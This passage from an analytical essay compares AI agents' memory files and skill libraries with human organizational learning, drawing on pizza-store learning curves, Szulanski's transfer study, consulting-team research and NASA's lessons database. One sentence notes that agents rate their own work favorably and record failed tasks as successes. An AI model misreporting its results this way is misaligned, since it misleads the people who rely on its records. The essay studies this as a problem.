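sessions. Suppose a manual has 50,000 tokens and the price is 13 cents per million tokens, as AnotherWrapper lists for Hy3. Reading the manual once costs about two thirds of a cent. If the harness sends it again at each of 50 steps, a session costs 32.5 cents. If training costs $5,000, an invented figure, it pays for itself after about 15,400 sessions. Caching that cut the reading charge by 80% would raise this to about 77,000.

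A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would reach the higher number in 11 weeks. By then, the finance department may have changed its software, and the company would have to train the model again, whereas anyone can correct the manual in minutes. A new model release would also require retraining. Training therefore suits stable knowledge that many sessions need, and text suits facts that change or concern only a few users. The formula leaves out the extra work agents do when they follow a memory file, which cost more than reading the file in the experiments above. A company that chooses text now can still train a model later, using the trajectories it has stored as training data.

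### The debate on continual learning

Patel's best argument against written notes is an analogy to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. No student could play well just from reading the notes, however good they became, because playing takes practice and constant adjustment. Patel, who had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast, thinks that users who improve a prompt after each failure are teaching models in much the same way.

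In another argument, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he noted that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job by themselves, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use before they start work.

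The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sceptical. He wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he works out how to make an AI do something, "that's it, it's done." On this view, teaching through text may be slow, but someone only has to do it once.

Each side can point to evidence from 2026. CL-bench supports Patel, because models often misapplied knowledge they had been given. So do the altered memories, because agents gained little from the content of many lessons. On the other side, human-written skills raised success by 16.6 points in SkillsBench, and Lee and colleagues' lessons came from the agents' own work. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests whether systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, also gives this side some support. Its two highest-ranked systems use plain in-context learning, which relies only on text in the context. With Sonnet 4.6,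 in-context learning scored 0.196 at an average cost of $30.43, while Claude Code scored 0.185 at $38.60. The differences are small and there are only six sequences, but a top score evidently did not require a more elaborate harness.

The saxophone analogy is weaker for skills that a model already has. A beginner can't play at all, whereas a coding model can already write the code for an instalment plan and lacks only the fact about the export, which one sentence can supply. The analogy fits better when the model lacks the ability itself, as in many of Patel's examples. He wanted help with editing and writing, where a good result depends on taste that even he might struggle to describe.

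In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted that in 2026 AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress. But he thought it might take another five to ten years for AI to learn on the job as well as a person does.

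## How well human organizations keep and share what they learn

A group of agents is more like a company's staff than the one person learning on the job in Patel's comparison, because what one member learns has to reach the others. Companies aren't very good at this either. Employees leave and take their knowledge with them, and the reports they file may go unread for years. Researchers and auditors have measured some of these losses, and their measurements are a more realistic standard for agents than perfect sharing.

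### How fast organizations forget

The cost of making something usually falls as a company makes more of it, because its staff find better ways to work. Economists call this a *learning curve*. The simplest version counts everything the company has ever made as experience, which assumes that nobody forgets anything. A more realistic version lets old experience fade:

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge at the start of period t, measured in units of output. The company made q(t − 1) units in the previous period, and λ is the share of its earlier knowledge that it retained over that period.

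Suppose a workshop builds 100 machines a month and retains 90% of its stock each month.

| Time since the start | Machines built | Stock of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 100 |
| 2 months | 200 | 0.9 × 100 + 100 = 190 |
| 3 months | 300 | 0.9 × 190 + 100 = 271 |
| 1 year | 1,200 | 718 |
| 3 years | 3,600 | 977 |
| 3 years, then 6 months without production | 3,600 | 519 |

The stock cannot pass 1,000, because at that point the workshop forgets as much each month as it learns. If the cost per machine falls by 20% whenever the stock doubles, the six idle months raise that cost by about 23%.

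The length of the period greatly affects what such figures mean. A company that retains 90% a month still has 28% of its old stock after a year, while one that retains 90% a week has less than half a percent.

Researchers can't observe K directly, so they look for the value of λ that best fits a company's cost records. If last month's output predicts today's costs better than output from two years ago does, λ is below 1. The estimate doesn't show why the older experience has stopped helping. Experienced staff may have left, or the company may have changed its product. Economists have found such forgetting in many industries, including some where production never stopped.

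Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, studied learning in 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, using a year and a half of weekly data. The stores' unit costs fell significantly as they gained experience, but that experience lost its value rapidly.

All 36 stores were franchises of the same corporation, but they belonged to 10 different owners. A store benefited from the experience of other stores only if they had the same owner. The average owner had three or four stores, so most of what the group had learned never reached any given store. The transfer may have required no more than an owner who visited all of his stores and carried good ideas from one to the next. Copilot's memory has a similar limit, since a lesson learned in one repository isn't available in another, even if the same model works in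 both.

An agent without memory retains nothing from one session to the next, so its λ is zero. Saving a lesson in a file raises λ to 1 for that lesson, which no workforce can match. But the lesson stays in the file even after it stops being true. If 2% of a store's entries become outdated each month and nobody removes them, 78% are still true after a year and 48% after three. Human forgetting has an advantage here, because staff who no longer remember an old procedure can't follow it by mistake.

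### Why good practices stay where they are

Large companies also struggle to spread good practices between their own units. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, reports that otherwise comparable units of one company often differed in performance by a factor of two, and sometimes by a factor of ten. Although a weaker unit could in principle copy a stronger one, General Motors, for example, had great difficulty moving manufacturing practices between its divisions.

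Managers usually blame motivation when a practice fails to spread between units. They think the unit with the better practice guards it and the other unit dislikes ideas it didn't come up with. To test this, Szulanski studied 122 attempts to transfer 38 practices within eight companies, including AT&T Paradyne, Chevron and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to accounting methods, and each required the coordinated work of many people. He sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit that was to adopt it and a third party, and received 271 responses.

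The questionnaires covered nine possible barriers and five measures of how difficult the transfer had been. One measure covered problems with the outcome, such as delays and cost overruns. The other four each covered one stage of the transfer: deciding on it, setting it up, getting the practice to work, and making it routine.

Szulanski then used canonical correlation, which weights each barrier and each measure of difficulty so that the weighted sum of the barriers correlates as closely as possible with the weighted sum of the measures. A barrier with a large weight does more to explain why some transfers were harder than others.

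| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacks the knowledge to recognize and apply the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The company as a whole doesn't support such transfers | 0.10 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| The receiving unit doesn't trust the source | 0.09 |
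| The source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The receiving unit has trouble keeping up new routines | −0.25 |

The top three barriers all concern knowledge or the contact through which people pass it on. A source's reluctance to share, the usual meaning of "hoarding," has the smallest weight.

The negative weight at the bottom of the table seems odd, since it means that units with a poor record of keeping up routines had easier transfers. Szulanski collected the answers four to eight months after each unit started using its new practice. He suggests that units that were good at keeping up routines were still attached to their old ones at that point and had to unlearn them first.

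The order of the top three barriers is fairly reliable, but the exact weights aren't. Because of missing answers, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. When Szulanski dropped the measure with the most gaps, he could use 142, and the same three barriers ranked highest while the smaller ones changed places. Failed transfers are also underrepresented, because companies seldom offered them for study. And each respondent rated both the barriers and the difficulty of the transfer, so someone who remembered a transfer as painful may have rated everything poorly. That would inflate the overall correlation of 0.87, though it doesn't obviously explain why knowledge barriers ranked above motivational ones.

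Units often change a practice to fit their own circumstances, which can make the transfer harder. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found this in 122 transfers within companies, although they had expected adaptation to ease transfers across borders. The analysis is again correlational, and units may have adapted the practices that were already giving them trouble. Still, a unit that changes a practice before understanding it can easily remove the part that made it work. Something similar happens when a model rewrites a lesson and drops the condition under which it applies.

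### When stored documents hurt

In Szulanski's cases, a company had decided to move a particular practice. Employees more often look for help on their own, by searching a database or calling a colleague. Haas and Hansen (2005), in *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, studied whether this helped 182 sales teams at a management consulting company they call Centra. Each team was bidding for a contract, so the study had an unusually clear measure of success, which was whether the client signed a letter of intent.

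The team leaders reported how much their team had used documents from the company's database and how many hours of help it had received from colleagues outside the team. They also rated the team's experience with that kind of work and gave the number of competing bidders. Centra won 67 of the 80 contracts for which it was the only bidder. The main analysis covers the other 102, of which it won 45.

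Highly experienced teams were more likely than inexperienced ones to lose if they used documents or colleagues' advice. Using documents also lowered a team's chances when it most needed to stand out from its competitors. In other situations, using the company's knowledge helped teams do better.

Haas and Hansen attribute the first result to the time spent searching, which a team could have spent on the proposal itself. An inexperienced team learns enough to make up for this. An experienced team already knows most of what it finds, but it still has to find, read and rework the documents. Suppose the search takes 20 hours. If it saves an inexperienced team 40 hours of research and an experienced team five, the inexperienced team comes out 20 hours ahead and the experienced one 15 hours behind. Similarly, a model that already solves most of its tasks has little to gain from memory and much to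 lose through regressions.

In a later paper, *Different knowledge, different benefits*, Haas and Hansen (2007) again studied 182 sales teams at a consulting company and found that stored documents saved time but didn't improve the quality of the work or convince clients of the team's competence. If documents save time on average, wasted hours can't be the whole reason documents hurt some bids, although experienced teams may be an exception. Reusing material from old proposals may also make a new one resemble them, which is a disadvantage when several firms are competing for the same client. Advice from experienced colleagues did improve the quality of the work, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Knowledge Sharing Deliver on Its Promises*.

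Neither study assigned documents to teams at random, so a team in trouble may have looked for more help. The 2005 analysis reduces this problem by controlling for the leader's sales experience, the size of the team, existing ties with the client and the company's experience in the field. Some leaders also answered after they knew the result, and might have blamed the documents for a loss. Leaders whose bids were still undecided gave similar answers, but there were only 20 of them, so this check is weak.

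A good document can also go unread because there are too many others like it. Hansen and Haas (2001), in *Competing for attention in knowledge markets*, studied how employees of a consulting company used its document database and found that they gave less attention to suppliers of documents on crowded topics. They argue that when information is plentiful, attention is scarce. Near-duplicates cause the same problem in skill libraries.

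### NASA's database of lessons

A shared store can go unused by many of its intended readers, as happened at NASA. NASA has kept a central collection of lessons since 1992, first on paper and from the mid-1990s in an online database called the Lessons Learned Information System. Its rules required project managers to consult the database before major milestones and to add their own lessons.

In 1999, NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars. One of them, the Mars Climate Orbiter, cost $75 million to develop and burned up in the atmosphere because its navigation software used English instead of metric units. NASA's investigations raised the concern that projects were not applying lessons from earlier missions, and Congress asked GAO, its audit agency, to look into it.

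GAO sent a survey to all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, who were responsible for about 240 programs and projects (GAO, *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process*, 2001). The table combines results from the full audit, GAO's *NASA* (2002), with one result that Nextgov (2001) reported.

| Managers who | Share |
|---|---|
| had not heard of the database before the survey | 27% |
| had submitted no lesson in the past two years | 43% |
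| had submitted at least one | 23% |
| had applied a lesson they found in the database | 17.5% |
| said that NASA's systems did not give them the right lesson at the right time | 58% |

The 43% apparently doesn't include managers who had never heard of the database, so roughly 70% had contributed nothing.

Lessons spread, but not very far. About 90% of managers said they knew the lessons from their own program very well. Only 15% said this of other programs at their own center, and none said it of programs at other centers. Most managers learned lessons from project reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues. GAO points out that a conversation doesn't pass a lesson on to the rest of the agency, and that nobody checks whether the lesson is right.

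NASA's database held more than 900 lessons. One official said that going through them took about two weeks, and a manager complained that he or she had to weed out irrelevant lessons to find a few "jewels". NASA screened lessons before adding them but never reviewed them again, so they stayed in the database indefinitely. The agency counted visits and searches, but not how often projects applied a lesson.

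Many managers also had little time to write up lessons, and some feared that describing a mistake would make them look incompetent. One told GAO that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up". This seems to conflict with Szulanski's finding that motivation matters little. The difference may be that his companies were copying successes, which are pleasant to talk about, whereas many of NASA's lessons came from failures. He also studied only transfers that companies had already begun, which leaves out cases where a manager kept quiet about a mistake and no transfer started.

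GAO recommended better search, more lessons from successful projects and rewards for sharing. NASA agreed and improved the search. But ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that managers rarely used the database. Of 28 managers whose science and space flight projects had launched since 2005, 16 had used it at some point and 12 had contributed to it. Managers described it as outdated, hard to use and irrelevant to their projects.

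The share of users isn't directly comparable with the much lower 17.5% in the earlier survey, which counted only managers who had applied a lesson. The later figure includes all managers who had used the database, even if they found nothing.

NASA had also relaxed its rules. Until 2007, managers had to submit lessons throughout a project. After that, they could wait until the end, when the project may have been running for years and people may have forgotten the details. In 2009, two senior officials asked NASA's centers to hold workshops while memories were fresh, but this brought no measurable improvement.

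Spending more didn't obviously produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, or $2,000 per lesson. The Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, or $94,000 per lesson, although some of its money paid for other kinds of knowledge sharing.

NASA's lessons database cost $782,000 in 2011. The Office of Inspector General questioned whether this was a prudent investment, while NASA's chief engineer considered it worthwhile. The chief engineer's view is easier to defend than the usage figures suggest, because a store of warnings can be valuable even if hardly anyone needs them in a given year. At $782,000 a year, the database would roughly pay for itself if it prevented one loss like the Climate Orbiter's every 96 years. But to judge whether it had prevented any failures, NASA would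 need to know when projects applied a lesson, and it didn't record that.

### What seems to help people share

Some of NASA's lessons were good. Engineers at its Goddard center learned from the Landsat 7 satellite to test devices that unfold in space, such as solar arrays, early in development, because early tests had revealed problems that could have caused a delay. Another lesson was to suspend construction work near mission-critical facilities 30 days before a launch. Both lessons specify what to do and when, which is also why the most useful agent skills worked.

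The Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed nearly 12 lessons a year to NASA's database between 2005 and 2010, while two other centers averaged one each. Four of NASA's ten centers didn't have the committee that was supposed to collect and review lessons, and six didn't connect lessons to their engineering standards. A lesson that becomes part of a standard reaches every engineer who follows it, including those who never open the database. The equivalent for agents would be to turn a lesson into a test, such as one that runs the billing program's accounting export after every change.

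GAO also visited organizations with a reputation for sharing knowledge well. Ford had a coordinator for best practices, and its chief executive wrote to employees every week about his own experiences. The World Bank spent about 3% of its administrative budget on sharing knowledge and had around 120 groups of employees who shared an interest, such as services for cities. At the time, NASA paid between $50,000 and $100,000 a year to run its database, whose administrator also had other duties.

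These examples suggest that sharing takes people's time as well as software, but they don't prove that it's worthwhile. GAO chose the organizations for their reputation and doesn't report how much sharing improved their employees' performance.

When GAO asked NASA's managers what would improve the sharing of lessons, their first choice was mentoring, in which an experienced person guides a newer one. They also suggested storytelling and discussions after a project. The later review found that NASA had come to favour other methods over the database, such as a magazine in which project managers describe their experience and an annual seminar that about a fifth of managers attended.

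### Which of these problems agents avoid

| Obstacle | In human organizations | Among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Members leave | NASA lost experienced managers to retirement, downsizing and industry. | Every instance is gone when its session ends, but its files remain. |
| Members keep knowledge to themselves | NASA's managers feared for their careers. | An instance writes down what its harness asks for, but companies restrict who may read it. |
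| Reading takes too long | Going through NASA's lessons took two weeks. | Reading takes minutes, but the context is limited. |
| Search is poor | 58% of NASA's managers couldn't get the right lesson in time. | Agents often miss the right entry or skill too. |
| Readers lack background | This was the largest barrier in Szulanski's study. | Copies share general knowledge, but not the writer's context. |
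| Nobody knows why something works | This was the second largest barrier. | Models also misjudge causes, but they can repeat a task to find out. |
| Advice expires | NASA didn't review lessons after adding them. | Entries also become outdated unless somebody checks them. |

The first row is less of an advantage than it seems. When an employee leaves a company, her colleagues still remember much of what she told them. A team of agents loses all its members every few hours, along with everything they didn't write down. A model upgrade replaces every agent on the same day, and the new model may not work well with the old one's skills. Agents therefore depend on written records much more than people do, and human organizations have not had encouraging results with written lessons.

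Agents don't hoard what they learn, and an instance has no career to protect by hiding its mistakes. But if Szulanski is right, hoarding was never the main obstacle to sharing knowledge, so removing it solves only a small part of the problem. Agents also leave out failures because they tend to rate their own work favorably, and an instance that counts a failed task as a success won't record what went wrong.

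Agents could save a lot of reading time. If NASA's lessons had 500 tokens each, 900 of them would come to 450,000 tokens, which an agent could read for about six cents at one current model's price of 13 cents per million tokens. That is too much text for many context windows, but a harness could divide it among nine instances and have each pass on only the lessons that matter for the project, and each review would still cost only a few cents. A human team could also divide the reading, and one NASA project did have its specialists go through the lessons in their own fields. But an official on a NASA project told GAO that working out how to judge which lessons applied had been laborious and costly.

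But an instance can read faster and still miss what is relevant, especially when the connection is as hidden as the one between monthly payments and the accounting export. NASA's managers also struggled to find what was relevant in a database that covered everything from management to technical causes of failure.

Copies of one model are less affected by Szulanski's largest barrier, which is that the recipient lacks the background to understand a practice. A human unit may need months of training to gain that background, whereas a new instance has the same general knowledge as the one that wrote the lesson. This advantage only holds between equally capable models. In the SkillsBench results, the weakest model gained little from skills that helped stronger models a lot, much like a unit without the background for a new practice.

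Agents could also have an advantage in finding out why something works. A company can't easily run a factory twice to test whether one step matters, but a harness can give the same task to ten instances with the step and ten without it, then compare the results. In the billing program, this would quickly show that the position of the odd cent matters to the export and that the wording of the customer's email doesn't. Most memory systems described so far instead have a model read one trajectory and guess the cause, which is roughly what a busy project manager does when filling in a form at the end of a mission.

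Szulanski describes how a unit uses a new practice badly at first, then solves the unexpected problems and improves over time. But the thousandth agent instance to open a skill starts from the same point as the first, unless somebody has improved the text in the meantime.

### Asking the author and judging the source

People can often make up for a poor record by talking to whoever wrote it. Haas explains in the Knowledge at Wharton article that direct contact works better for sharing knowledge that is hard to write down, while documents suit procedures and data. The person asking can describe their case, and the expert can say which part of the advice applies and what else to look out for. An expert who has never seen the exact problem may still know a similar one.

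This may be why advice improved the consultants' work and documents didn't. A document contains what its author thought future readers would need. Somebody who wrote "put odd cents on the last instalment" probably didn't think of payments that a customer splits between two cards, but would immediately know how to handle them if asked.

An instance that reads an entry usually can't ask the author about it, because the instance that wrote it no longer exists. But if the harness saved the author's full trajectory, it could load that record into a new instance of the same model and ask that instance instead. The new instance would have the same weights and the same text in context as the author had, so its answer should be about as good. A company can't do this with a retired engineer. The method would take a lot of compute, since the new instance has to process the whole record to answer one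 question, and it would recover only what is in the record. For an entry that thousands of sessions rely on, though, the compute per session would be small.

People also judge advice by who gives it. An engineer may know that one colleague is careful and another jumps to conclusions, or that a report comes from a project with different equipment. But people may also resist a good idea because it comes from a unit with a poor reputation. Szulanski measured this barrier and found that its weight was small. An agent harness can show an entry's author and date, but when every author is an instance of the same model, the name is little help in judging which of them was right. Instances also can't see a colleague hesitate, and a model's text can sound just as confident when it is a guess.

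An experienced employee will sometimes refuse to follow a written rule that makes no sense in the situation. Agents tend to treat instruction files as direct requests, so a wrong line in one may do more harm than the same line in a human manual. But agents see the file every time because the harness supplies it. NASA's managers had to open their database themselves, and 12 of the 28 in the later review had not used it for their projects.

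### Comparing people and agents on the same work

The figures from these studies of human organizations can't be compared directly with those for AI agents. For example, 17.5% of NASA managers had applied a lesson from the database, and Opus 4.6 opened all the right skills from a list of five in 31% of runs. The first figure is a share of people, over however long they had known about the database, while the second is a share of attempts at tasks for which the right skill was known to exist. Nobody knows how many of NASA's projects had a relevant lesson in the database.

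The measures of success also differ. The pizza study measured costs, Szulanski asked participants how difficult a transfer had been, and Haas and Hansen looked at contracts won. Most experiments with agents count tasks solved, usually within hours after an agent writes the lesson. A human organization may take months to adopt a practice and years to forget it, but hardly any agent experiment has run long enough to show what happens to a store after several reorganizations.

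To compare engineers and agents directly, a researcher could give a series of related tasks to several teams of each. Each team would work both with and without an earlier team's notes, and some facts about the project would change along the way. Because agents and engineers would start from different levels, the researcher should compare how much the notes improved each group's performance. In some trials, the engineers should also be allowed to call the people who wrote the notes, because NASA's managers and the consultants got much of their help that way. Without those calls, the test would measure only how well people learn from documents, which, judging by the record, seems to be one of the things they do worst.
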